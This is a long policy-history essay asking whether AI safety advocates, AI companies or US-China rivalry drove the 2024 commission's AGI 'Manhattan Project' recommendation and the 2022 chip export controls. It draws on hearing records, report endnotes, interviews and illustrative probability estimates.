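We can learn little from Altman's choice of words, because Americans have proposed Manhattan Projects for all sorts of goals. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) tracked the phrase with Google's news alerts and found that somebody called for a new one nearly every week. He listed proposals for cancer, AIDS, solar power, fusion, thorium reactors, global warming, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and protecting the island of Manhattan from rising seas. At that rate, people would have made more than 500 such calls between his article and the commission's report.

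Politicians liked the phrase too. In a 2008 presidential debate, the journalist Tom Brokaw asked Barack Obama and John McCain whether the government should fund a Manhattan-style project for energy or 100,000 garages like those that produced Silicon Valley. Neither really answered, according to GOOD's *When someone says we need a new Manhattan Project*, but after Obama won and the economy needed a stimulus, proposals for Manhattan Projects were suddenly everywhere, including in Congress. In *New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy*, Senator Lamar Alexander (2019) offered his Republican colleagues a five-year program as an alternative to the Democrats' Green New Deal.

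The pandemic made the idea of a new Manhattan Project more respectable. Operation Warp Speed, the public-private partnership that helped to produce two COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, seemed to show that federal money and direction could still produce an invention on demand. RealClearPolicy (2021) observed that the notion that the country needed more Manhattan Projects and more Warp Speeds was increasingly popular in Washington by January 2021. The commission's design is closer to Warp Speed than to Los Alamos, because the government would pay companies and leave them to do much of the work.

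So the name is no evidence that the commissioners had read Hammond, Aschenbrenner or anyone else in AI safety. But the commissioners also adopted the original project's reason for hurry, the fear that a hostile power would get the weapon first. People who want a Manhattan Project for cancer or clean energy are mostly thinking of the money, the scientists and the deadline, and don't fear that an enemy will succeed first and dominate the world. That fear requires a belief that AGI would be decisive in the way a bomb is, and the popularity of the phrase can't explain where the belief came from.

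### The draft order of July 2024

Four months before the commission reported, people close to Donald Trump had drafted an executive order to start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, according to the Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024). The order would also require an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and the newspaper thought the plan would favour the Silicon Valley investors who were then moving to Trump's side. Business Insider reported that the draft had a section called "Make America First in AI", and linked the draft to Larry Kudlow, Trump's former economic adviser, and the America First Policy Institute.

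The draft is good evidence for other causes. Its supporters wanted military strength and fewer rules, as the commercial explanation would predict, and fewer rules was the opposite of what most safety advocates were asking for. People who might soon be in power had a plan for government AI projects that showed no obvious influence from anyone who feared losing control of AI.

But the draft came out about six weeks after *Situational Awareness*, so the date alone doesn't rule out Aschenbrenner's influence. The draft also proposed industry-led agencies to study AI models and protect them from foreign powers, which resembles his demand for tighter security at the labs. This resemblance is weak evidence of his influence, since anyone who thought AI was valuable would want to stop China from stealing it.

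The more important difference is that the reports describe several projects for military technology, whereas the commission wanted a single program to acquire AGI. If Trump's allies had carried out their draft, the Pentagon might have bought many drones and targeting systems. Safety advocates would have had reasons to dislike that too, but the race they blame themselves for is the race to build AGI.

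### Why the two explanations conflict

One defense of safety advocates is that rivalry and technical progress would have produced a race whatever people published, so the essays and warnings of the last decade did no harm. Anyone who makes this argument would also have to excuse Palantir, Scale AI and OpenAI, because their advertisements and testimony would have made little difference either.

According to the commercial explanation, a few companies told officials a frightening story about China, and the officials acted on it. Anyone who accepts this can't dismiss the safety advocates' warnings as a cause by arguing that governments don't respond to stories. They would need to show that officials listened to companies and not to safety advocates, for instance because companies had more lobbyists, more money or better access.

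Evidence about China also helps distinguish the commercial explanation from the structural one. The less China was racing in 2024, the more likely it is that somebody in America created the impression that it was, which strengthens the commercial explanation and weakens the structural one. Evidence of a secret Chinese project would do the opposite. Defenders of the safety advocates contradict themselves if they claim both that China forced America to race and that companies invented the Chinese race.

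Rivalry with China and corporate lobbying together are a more believable explanation than either alone. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to anything will get it done. Rivalry had already made officials fearful, so companies could persuade them to support the race, and lobbyists used that fear to promote the policies they wanted.

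This combination explains a lot, but it is a weaker defence than either explanation on its own because it allows for other causes too. Suppose an official will support a race to AGI only if they believe three things: that China is a threat, that AGI is near, and that the first country to build it will dominate the rest. Rivalry is enough to explain the first belief, and technical progress and company publicity could explain the second. Without the third, the official may still vote for more military AI and lighter regulation but has no reason to race to build AGI first.

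Companies could have supplied that belief too, and Altman's 2017 pitch suggests that one did. Whether this pressure was independent of safety advocates depends on the company. Meta, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz had commercial reasons for talking about China and owed little to safety advocates. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify because their founders were partly acting on the same fears as the advocates. Up to November 2024, the other companies in Liu's account wanted military contracts, freedom to develop facial recognition and the defeat of a California safety bill, and none of them asked the government to race to AGI in the statements she quotes.

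## What the commission's own record shows about its sources

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission left a long public record, which can be checked for signs that safety advocates, AI companies or defence contractors gave it the idea of an AGI race. The technology chapter of its 2024 report lists three kinds of source: a hearing on 1 February 2024, consultations with unnamed experts, and published research.

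### The hearing of February 2024

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing record, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists nine witnesses on three panels.

| Panel | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Risks of Chinese information technology products in the United States | Nazak Nikakhtar (the law firm Wiley Rein), Ivan Tsarynny (Feroot Security), Jack Corrigan (CSET) |
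| China's race to transform its military through AI and quantum technology | Jacob Stokes (CNAS), Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga (RAND), Edward Parker (RAND) |
| China's progress in commercial uses of emerging technologies | Ngor Luong (CSET), Michelle Rozo (National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology), Jeffrey Nadaner (the data company Govini) |

CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, and RAND is a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government.

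The commissioners cited Stokes, among others, for the view that AI will be central to China's military strategy because it could help Chinese forces exploit weak points in American systems and make decisions faster than American commanders. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had told them that generative AI could make Chinese online influence operations cheaper, larger, more convincing and harder to detect. Luong supplied figures on Chinese research spending. She and two CSET colleagues had also found that most of the state-backed funds meant to steer money into industries such as AI "fail to live up to their ambitions".

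Parker discussed quantum technology. He thought code-breaking and the other most important uses of quantum computers were unlikely before 2030. He advised that any export controls on these machines should make clear whether American firms could sell foreigners remote access to them. Rozo described how AI speeds up biological research and thought China was better organised to combine the two fields.

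None of these points is about AGI or makes a case for a crash program to build it. Luong's finding is, if anything, a warning about state-directed technology drives. The commissioners didn't use everything the witnesses told them, so the chapter can't prove that nobody mentioned AGI that day. But if one of the experts had proposed an AGI program, the commission's staff would have had an obvious source for the report's first recommendation, and they cited nobody for it.

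A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum searched the report's list of testimonies for people close to the movement and found only the two from CSET, which Open Philanthropy had helped start. After skimming both, the commenter thought their tone leaned vaguely towards an arms race but saw no claim that clearly encouraged one.

The commenter's count is too low if the test is a shared funder. Open Philanthropy had also funded CNAS and RAND, so five of the nine witnesses worked for organisations with this tie to the safety community. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had earlier led CSET. But a shared funder is weak evidence of what a witness believes. Parker is a physicist who testified about quantum computers, and nothing the commissioners took from him, Beauchamp-Mustafaga or Stokes depends on the idea that AI could escape human control or suddenly settle the balance of power.

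Michael Kuiken, who says he proposed the AGI program, is not among the seven serving commissioners listed in the record, and he had probably not joined yet. He is unlikely to have got the idea by attending the hearing, though he could have read the testimony afterwards.

### What Helberg argued before the essay appeared

Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who later told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, co-chaired the hearing. He made much of the case for a race in his opening statement, four months before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*.

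Helberg described AI as "a factory for intelligence, a system that can solve any puzzle". His examples were finding a software flaw, locating tanks in a satellite image and predicting an adversary's response. He thought the greatest risk to America was underestimating how far intelligence would change military power in the next ten years. He wanted "technology dominance" to be the country's "north star".

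He supported this by pointing out that China has about four times America's population, so if its workers became as productive as American ones, its economy could be four times as large as America's, and perhaps its military too. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing." He also compared Israel with Nigeria, which has more than 21 times as many people but a smaller economy and a weaker military, and attributed the difference to technology.

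Helberg's argument is for staying ahead indefinitely, and it would apply to batteries or machine tools as well as AI. In his arithmetic, China wins by catching up across the whole economy over many years, whereas a race to AGI is won by the first country to build one particular machine, even if the other is only a few months behind. Helberg's "factory for intelligence" comes close to describing such a machine, but he didn't call it AGI, give a date for it or ask the government to build it.

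So if Aschenbrenner influenced Helberg, he didn't have to convince him that China was dangerous, that AI would decide wars or that America had to dominate. At most he could have added the target and the urgency. The commission was even using the word "race" already, since the second panel's title described China as racing to transform its military.

Helberg also had a commercial connection, as an adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, whose promotion of military AI is part of the commercial explanation for the race. He may well have heard the defence industry's arguments often. But Palantir mainly sells software that helps armed forces use AI, and the recommendation names AI, cloud and data center firms as candidates for long contracts. Palantir could have gained from the added words "and others", or from a general rise in military spending on AI, but it would not have been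 the obvious winner.

Helberg's job and CSET's funding each show a possible route for an idea to reach the commission, but not that anyone used it. It would therefore be inconsistent to treat the job as proof that Palantir wrote the recommendation while dismissing the funding as irrelevant. Kuiken says the idea was his.

### The chapter and its endnotes

Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages where the commissioners recommended that America race to build it.

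The technology chapter fits his description. Its section on AI covers 27 pages and has about 250 endnotes. The words "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the section or its notes, and neither do the names Aschenbrenner, Bostrom, Amodei, Yudkowsky or Russell. The phrase "situational awareness" appears once, in the ordinary military sense, in a passage about how AI might help Chinese commanders understand a battlefield.

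The two claims that make AI sound most worth racing for came from a bank and a consulting firm. The section opens with the claim that leadership in AI could "reshape the global balance of power", and its endnote cites a December 2023 report from Goldman Sachs. The staff took their estimate of AI's economic value, up to $4.4 trillion a year, from McKinsey.

The commission's staff cited some work by people connected with AI safety. To define "compute," they cited a paper on governing computing power by Girish Sastry and colleagues, several of whom work on preventing AI disasters. But they cited the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the safety field, for a closely related definition, so they seem to have been doing ordinary research on a technical term.

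A better example is an article by Helen Toner of CSET, a former member of OpenAI's board, with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. Forbes had called a Chinese model named WuDao 2.0 a "bigger, stronger, faster AI" because it had ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as OpenAI's GPT-3. Toner and her co-authors replied that more parameters don't make a system better without matching increases in data and computing power. The staff repeated their argument. Here, someone close to the safety community was telling the commission that China was less impressive than it looked, the opposite of what we would expect if the charge against safety advocates were true.

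The section's one passage on AI safety is about diplomacy. The staff noted that China had attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. They called this "surface-level engagement" and stressed that China had made few firm commitments on military AI. So the commissioners had at least heard of AI safety, but in their chapter they used it mainly to judge China's sincerity.

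The chapter's part on quantum technology also includes the idea that the first country to master a technology will dominate. The staff quoted Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who says that whichever nation enjoys quantum supremacy "will dominate the future of the global system". Safety advocates had hardly discussed quantum computers, so the commissioners could have learned to think in much the same way about AGI from ordinary defence writing. This weakens the strongest argument against safety advocates, which is that they taught Washington to see AGI as a race with a decisive winner.

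But the commissioners read Herman's claim and didn't ask for a Manhattan Project for quantum computers. Either they didn't believe him, or they thought the technology was too far off, as Parker's testimony would suggest. A prediction of dominance wasn't enough by itself. Somebody also had to persuade them that AGI was real and close, and nothing in the chapter indicates who did.

### A recommendation that the analysis does not support

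The chapter's analysis of AI would not, on its own, lead a reader to expect an emergency program. The staff judged that America led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. They reported estimates that Chinese companies were at least one or two years behind in generative AI, and thought China was unlikely to catch up on its own in mass-producing the best AI chips with current technology. At the end of the chapter they raised three practical worries about AI, none of which an AGI program would address: Chinese firms could rent American chips through the cloud, they could build on models that American companies had released openly, and existing export controls might need regular review.

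The staff came closest to the recommendation when they wrote that the US government had begun "meeting with leading AI, AI GPU, and data center companies" about building more data centers and finding the electricity to run them. (GPUs are the chips used to train most AI models.) The endnote refers to a White House meeting on 12 September 2024. The recommendation asks for long contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies". The two lists are similar, and both passages concern how the government could help the industry build faster, so the meeting is a plausible model for this part of the proposal. Judging by the chapter, it is at least as likely a source as anything by Aschenbrenner, although anyone writing about the AI industry in 2024 might have made the same list.

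The gap between the analysis and the recommendation suggests that the AGI proposal did not come from the staff's research. A commissioner probably proposed it, which fits Kuiken's account. If so, the endnotes record what the staff read and are only indirect evidence of what persuaded Kuiken.

Lovely also criticised the report's quality. According to the commission's chapter, the "generative model ChatGPT-3" surprised China's AI industry in late 2022, but no product of that name existed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chat program, with a model called GPT-3.5. The staff also called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company, and wrote that generative models can "transmit algorithms into text". Lovely took this phrase to be a garbled paraphrase of a McKinsey definition. He thought a commission proposing an AI arms race should have asked someone who knew the subject to read a draft.

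One reader replied that these mistakes were irrelevant, because a person can understand very little about AI products and still see that AGI would be enormously important. That is a fair defence of the recommendation. Lovely also made a mistake when he said the whole report had 344 endnotes, since the technology chapter alone has 626.

The errors are more useful evidence of who helped write the chapter. An AI safety researcher would have noticed "ChatGPT-3" at once, and an OpenAI lobbyist would probably not have let "OpenAI, a closed model" through. It seems unlikely, then, that either group worked closely with the staff on the text about AI. Again, the errors are weaker evidence about the recommendation, because Kuiken could have taken advice from someone who never saw the rest of the chapter.

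### From February to November

The dates show that Aschenbrenner could have influenced the commission. At its February hearing on technological rivalry, Helberg did not mention AGI in his opening statement. Aschenbrenner published his essay in June. The chapter's newest sources date from mid-October, so the staff were still revising it more than four months after the essay came out. In November, the commission named AGI as its first target.

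But other things happened in the same months. In July the Washington Post reported that Trump's allies had drafted an order for military "Manhattan Projects", and in September the White House met with AI and data center companies. Kuiken also seems to have joined the commission after the hearing. A new member with his own ideas would explain why AGI came up in November but not in February, even if nobody at the commission had read Aschenbrenner.

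The essay reached people with power. Axios had summarised it for a Washington audience, and in September 2024 Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter and a former White House adviser, recommended it on social media. One forum commenter later guessed that her post might have mattered more than the commission's report, because Trump cares so much about personal loyalty. This is good evidence that the essay had spread well beyond Silicon Valley, and it could be important for what the Trump administration did later, but it reveals little about Kuiken, whom a Democratic leader had appointed.

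Neither Helberg nor Kuiken credited Aschenbrenner in their remarks to reporters. Helberg gave Reuters no source for his claim about China and did not answer Lovely's request for comment. Kuiken told Axios that AGI was where everyone was headed. That seems to reflect what the AI companies were doing more than Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay, but he might have said the same thing even if he had just read it.

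Several forum members were nevertheless confident that the essay had played a part. One wrote that it had once seemed silly and self-important to worry that defence leaders would change policy because of "some random internet charity nerds", but that they turned out to be listening. However, the main evidence for this was the recommendation itself. It is circular to infer from the recommendation that the commissioners read the essay, and then to use that reading to explain the recommendation.

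### How much a missing citation should count

Historians and political scientists often have to judge influence from incomplete records like this one. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two useful tests. A "hoop test" checks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. Failing it seriously weakens the claim, while passing it shows only that the claim could be true. A "smoking gun" test checks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. Finding such evidence nearly proves the claim, but failing to find it proves little, because most people who influence a decision leave no such trace.

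For Aschenbrenner's essay to have contributed to the AGI recommendation, it had to come first, and it did. Someone involved in the recommendation also had to encounter its argument, directly or through someone else, before the commissioners settled the text. That is likely enough given how widely the essay circulated, but nobody has shown it. A message in which Kuiken sent colleagues the essay along with a draft of the recommendation would be strong evidence that the essay contributed, but no such message is public.

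The commissioners don't always cite what influenced their recommendations, so a missing citation doesn't rule out a source's influence. The recommendations in the technology chapter have no endnotes, and the first note comes in the introduction that follows them. An official body might also prefer not to cite an essay that a 22-year-old investor had published on his own website.

The lack of a citation is only weak evidence that the essay didn't contribute, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that the essay contributed, and that the chance of the report not citing it is 90 per cent if it did and 98 per cent if it didn't. Out of 1,000 cases, the essay would have contributed in 400, and 360 of those would have no citation. Of the other 600, 588 would have none. The essay would therefore have contributed in 360 of the 948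 cases without a citation, or 38 per cent, which is two points below the starting estimate.

If the commission cited its influences so consistently that only 20 per cent of influential essays went uncited, the estimate would fall from 40 to 12 per cent.

The table applies the same method to other evidence, starting from 40 per cent each time. The first three rows are facts from the record, and the last two are possible discoveries. All the probabilities are illustrative.

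| Evidence | Chance of it if the essay contributed | Chance of it if the essay did not | New estimate that the essay contributed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The report does not cite the essay | 90% | 98% | 38% |
| The recommendation does not ask for tighter security at AI labs | 50% | 70% | 32% |
| Helberg did not name AGI in February | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| A draft from before June 2024 already names AGI | 5% | 30% | 10% |
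| Kuiken sent colleagues the essay with a draft | 30% | 2% | 91% |

The second row has had too little attention. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand was to stop Chinese spies from stealing the labs' work. A commission focused on China should have found this the most attractive part of his essay, yet its AGI recommendation doesn't mention theft. This is evidence against the recommendation having been drafted directly from the essay. It is weaker evidence against a looser influence, in which a commissioner remembered only that AGI was close and that America had to get there first.

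If the three known facts were independent, they would together lower the estimate from 40 to about 34 per cent. An estimate that started at 10 or 80 per cent would also change little. It would be a mistake to lower the figure again for each missing name or word, such as Aschenbrenner, Bostrom and "superintelligence". A staff that avoided speculative writing about AI would leave out all of them, so these absences are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

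Similarly, few people would conclude that companies had no influence just because the commission's AI section doesn't cite Altman's reported pitch for an AGI project or any request from Palantir for one. The commission's drafts from February to November 2024, and Kuiken's correspondence from the same months, would be much better evidence than its citations. If a draft mentioned AGI before June, Aschenbrenner's essay can't have been the reason. If AGI first appeared in the autumn, the drafts might at least show who suggested it and what documents they attached.

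## Export controls and the safety-funded policy network in Washington

The history of the October 2022 chip export controls is much clearer than that of the commission's AGI proposal, because several of the officials who designed the controls had published their ideas beforehand and have since described the work in interviews. Many of them came from CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy helped to start. The controls are the best-documented case of AI safety money and people changing American policy towards China.

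### What the October 2022 rule did

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and told officials to deny them by default. The rule also covered machines for making advanced chips. Lawfare explained that it barred Americans from providing services to Chinese factories that made certain advanced memory chips, and that it aimed to stop China from getting American goods or software for building its own chipmaking equipment. Foreign firms had to comply too, under a provision that lets Washington control goods made anywhere in the world with American technology.

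CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called the new export controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* credits the administration with foresight because the controls came less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since they predate the excitement about chatbots, someone in government must already have thought that computing power for AI was worth a confrontation with China.

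### The people and the money

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes two main sources of ideas outside government, CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress set up the NSCAI, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired it. In 2021 it recommended controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment", as quoted by the law firm MassPoint. A WIRED investigation, summarised by Transformer, also traced the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

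| Person | Earlier work | Post in the Biden administration |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Researcher on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; member of the NSCAI; first director of CSET | White House science office |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | National Security Council, coordinator for technology |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | White House, later special adviser on AI |
| Saif Khan | CSET | National Security Council, director for technology |
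| Chris McGuire | Led research at the NSCAI | White House |

Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer doesn't connect any of the fellows with the October rule or the 2024 commission.

The former officials' accounts suggest that a small group had a large effect. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview, Buchanan recalled that he, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire and Teddy Collins arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power mattered, at a time when few people in government cared about AI. He said that national security adviser Jake Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope". Former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and brought the departments of Commerce, Defense,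 Energy and State into line.

They had precedents from Donald Trump's first administration, which had restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, extended American rules to foreign factories, and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its best chipmaking machines from China. McGuire said this had shown that the government had the legal tools. Biden wanted the controls narrow, but he told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. Officials found it easier to act after China fired missiles around Taiwan in August 2022, following House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit.

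Some tighter controls on chipmaking equipment were therefore likely regardless of who worked in the White House. But without this group, the US government would have been much less likely to ban sales of advanced AI chips to all of China before most politicians had heard of large language models. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that the ban on AI chips was one of the biggest surprises.

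That is good evidence that people from an organisation safety donors had funded had influence, but not that all of them shared the donors' fears. Matheny had studied existential risk. Buchanan says he moved to AI from cyber operations because AI raised larger questions, and that between 2018 and 2020 he became sure it was important for international affairs. In their accounts, neither he nor Chhabra mentions loss of control as a reason for the 2022 rule.

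### What CSET asked for

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should control exports of several emerging technologies, including AI. It received 245 comments by the January deadline. In one of them, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) mostly advised restraint. He thought controls on AI software would drive foreign researchers away from American companies and do little to stop the software from spreading. He also opposed controls on AI chips, because he expected them to push other countries to make their own.

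His example was a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight. After the US government stopped Intel from supplying its processors, the builders used Chinese ones, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and Chinese chipmakers gained the money and the experience.

Matheny did want controls on the equipment that makes chips. A lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon, cost about $120 million and was too large and fragile to smuggle easily. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold more than 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) repeated most of this advice, but its advice against broad restrictions on chips applied only until the government had restricted the equipment.

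Two months later, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) estimated that the equipment controls would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, and its quality-adjusted share from 3 to 0.2 per cent. China would then have to buy its best chips from democracies, which could refuse the Chinese military and police while selling to ordinary businesses. Khan and Flynn wanted those commercial sales to continue, since Chinese factories would otherwise gain the customers.

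The October rule went further by also cutting off ordinary Chinese businesses from the best AI chips. If the rule was CSET's plan put into practice, this change needs explaining. Buchanan points to a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and his colleagues, which showed that AI models improved predictably as developers used more computing power. GPT-3 soon provided a striking demonstration. On his account, if computing power determined who had the best AI, selling China the chips would give away the advantage that the equipment controls protected.

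Chhabra also rejects the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argued that Trump's actions against ZTE and Huawei had convinced Chinese leaders that such dependence was risky, and that they would buy American chips only until they could make their own.

The CSET papers give national security and human rights as the reasons for controls. They mention weapons, spying, surveillance and the danger of democracies losing their lead in AI, but not machines escaping human control. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* comes closest to that concern when it says that control over chip production would help democracies ensure that AI develops "safely and ethically".

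The administration also defended the rule without mentioning AGI. Buchanan says nuclear weapons and code-breaking alone were reason enough for the controls. Chhabra, one of the rule's architects, had a larger reason than the weapons argument that persuaded officials. He says the progress of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, but that officials found it easiest to understand that the chips went into computers for designing weapons. He concedes that such computers use too few chips for export controls to affect them much.

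### Triolo's argument about compute governance

Compute governance is the idea of controlling AI through the chips it needs. Anyone can copy software, but only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments can count the chips and decide who gets them. In principle, a government could apply this power to every developer, for example by requiring safety tests before a company trains a very large model.

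Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in The Cairo Review that this idea first became popular among AI alignment researchers. He names Nick Bostrom as an indirect influence and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, as a more direct one. At first, he says, people worried about misuse by anyone. During 2021 and 2022 they came to focus on China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first, and a method for making all AI safer became a campaign to hold China back. Former CSET staff, he says, took this view into the White House and "heavily influenced" Sullivan.

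Triolo believes the campaign damages safety. He argues that no set of safety rules can work worldwide without China, and that Chinese officials have little reason to agree to any while Washington is trying to cripple their industry. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he adds that controls which officials presented as narrow have spread across much of the chip industry. Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, a consultancy whose clients may include companies that lose money from the controls, though that doesn't make him wrong.

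Triolo is right about the people involved but less reliable on where the idea came from. The focus on China began well before 2021. CSET was already writing about a democratic lead in January 2019, and Khan and Flynn named China in the title of their April 2020 paper. Bostrom is also a doubtful source for the idea. In a passage that Triolo quotes in a footnote, Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage from a breakthrough in algorithms than from controlling most of the world's computing power. Long before any of these writings, the United States and its allies withheld military technology from the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War.

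Officials in Washington already understood choke points without help from safety researchers. The researchers and their colleagues contributed the less obvious belief that computing power was what to restrict.

### Whether the network was hawkish

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum have argued about this with very uneven evidence. One participant had heard that much of the policy world around Open Philanthropy was hawkish, and that several of its leaders broadly agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. The participant put the chance that this was true at about 50 per cent, warned that it was second-hand, and asked senior people at Open Philanthropy and RAND to state their positions. This rumour should carry no weight beside the papers and interviews.

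Another participant remembered CSET as strongly against escalation. Its researchers had done substantial early work showing that China was less advanced in AI than Washington believed, partly because they thought false fears made an arms race more likely. Flynn's remark that AI leadership was "America's to lose" is consistent with that account, and so is Helen Toner's article with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, which the commission's staff used to play down a Chinese model.

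This work is a good answer to the charge that CSET invented a Chinese threat. It answers the charge of hostility less well, because China's weakness was also part of the case for export controls. Khan and Flynn showed at length that China's chip industry was far behind and depended on foreign machines, which made China less frightening but also made the controls look likely to succeed.

People in the same circle openly disagreed. In August 2019, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe warned Washington in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* not to stoke hostility through "exclusionary policies such as export controls", and said it might need to cooperate with China on AI safety research. But they made an exception for chipmaking equipment, where they thought controls could plausibly work. All three had ties to a centre at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Matheny had once worked. They thanked Flynn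 for his comments, and he thanked Leung for hers in his CSET paper six months later.

By 2021 some of them had also examined tools for speeding up AI. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), which Khan co-wrote, reviewed ten powers that the US government could use over AI. One was the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating in the commission's proposal. According to the paper, the government could plausibly use the Act to have its own orders for AI chips filled first, but was unlikely to do so without much greater alarm about national security. The paper made no recommendations, and anyone who works on Pentagon contracts would know about the Act, so the paper can't show where the commissioners got the idea.

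The NSCAI more openly favoured acceleration. Besides export controls, it wanted more federal money for AI research and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Matheny was a member, so he shares some responsibility for the report. But the commission's chairman and many of its other members came from the technology industry and had their own reasons to want such spending.

### Whether export controls are race policy

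The forum member who remembered CSET as a calming influence said some people there had still liked export controls because the controls set China back without bringing the United States closer to AGI. If, for example, American companies were going to build AGI in 2032 and Chinese companies in 2033, controls that delayed China by two years would give America a three-year lead, and its researchers would still have until 2032 to learn how to control the system. A crash program that brought the American date forward to 2030 would produce the same lead but leave two fewer years for safety research.

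On this reasoning, controls alone are not race policy, since they don't aim to make anyone reach AGI sooner. The reasoning holds only if controls don't change when the United States would reach AGI. Khan and Flynn expected chipmaking capacity that China lost to move to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, which would leave American AI companies with more chips. Controls also have an opposite effect, because a chipmaker that loses sales has less to spend on research. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, but Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled over the same period, so the loss was not crippling.

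The purpose of the controls also matters. Three weeks before the October rule, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls and American industrial policy as two halves of a strategy to widen the gap in computing power. Industrial policy of that kind can speed up American AI, so an official who adopts both halves is racing, even if the export rule alone would not count as race policy.

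The commission proposed an emergency program, but it could have drawn the opposite lesson from the export controls. If the controls were keeping China behind, America had less need for such a program.

### Hostility, or time for safety

Whatever we call the controls, the case against them is that when a government tries to stop a rival from developing an important technology, the rival will probably treat it as an enemy. One observer called the October rule "an act of war", according to The Wire China, and Beijing later restricted exports of critical minerals to the United States. In November 2026, *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (Hu and Liu, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, still presented chip limits as part of a broad American effort to hold China back.

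The controls also give China little to gain by holding back, because its leaders still wouldn't get the chips if they promised not to build AGI. Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation", so Washington couldn't offer to ease them as a reward for restraint. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues instead that Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI to obtain limits that bind both countries, since China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The threat would work only if China believed that agreeing would spare it the throttling.

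Triolo's worse fear is that, because Taiwan makes the best AI chips, Beijing might move against the island if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

Some evidence contradicts the strongest form of this argument, that the controls drove China into a race. China wanted independence in chips before 2022, and its 2025 national AI plan still did not mention AGI. Discussion of safety also continued after the controls. China attended Britain's AI summit a year after the October rule, and Triolo himself was at a meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China introduced a network of AI safety organisations. He is more convincing when he says that American blacklists make it harder for some Chinese groups to attend international conferences. The controls may have limited cooperation without starting a race.

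The argument for the controls is that they give the United States more time. Chhabra says the race would be much tighter if China had the chips as well as the engineers and the electricity. The United States might then cut corners on safety for fear of losing, which is why Amodei also wants a buffer.

It is unclear how much the controls have slowed China's AI development. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, and sold them legally until the US government restricted them too in October 2023. Buchanan regrets that officials chose the wrong technical measure in 2022 and were late to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said that sales of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began.

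Buchanan also says that America gets "zero points" for a lead if it doesn't use the time. He wants it to use that time to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies before a rival does. An official could follow his advice completely without giving safety researchers any extra time. The October rule required nothing of American AI companies, so whether it helped safety depended on what they chose to do with their lead.

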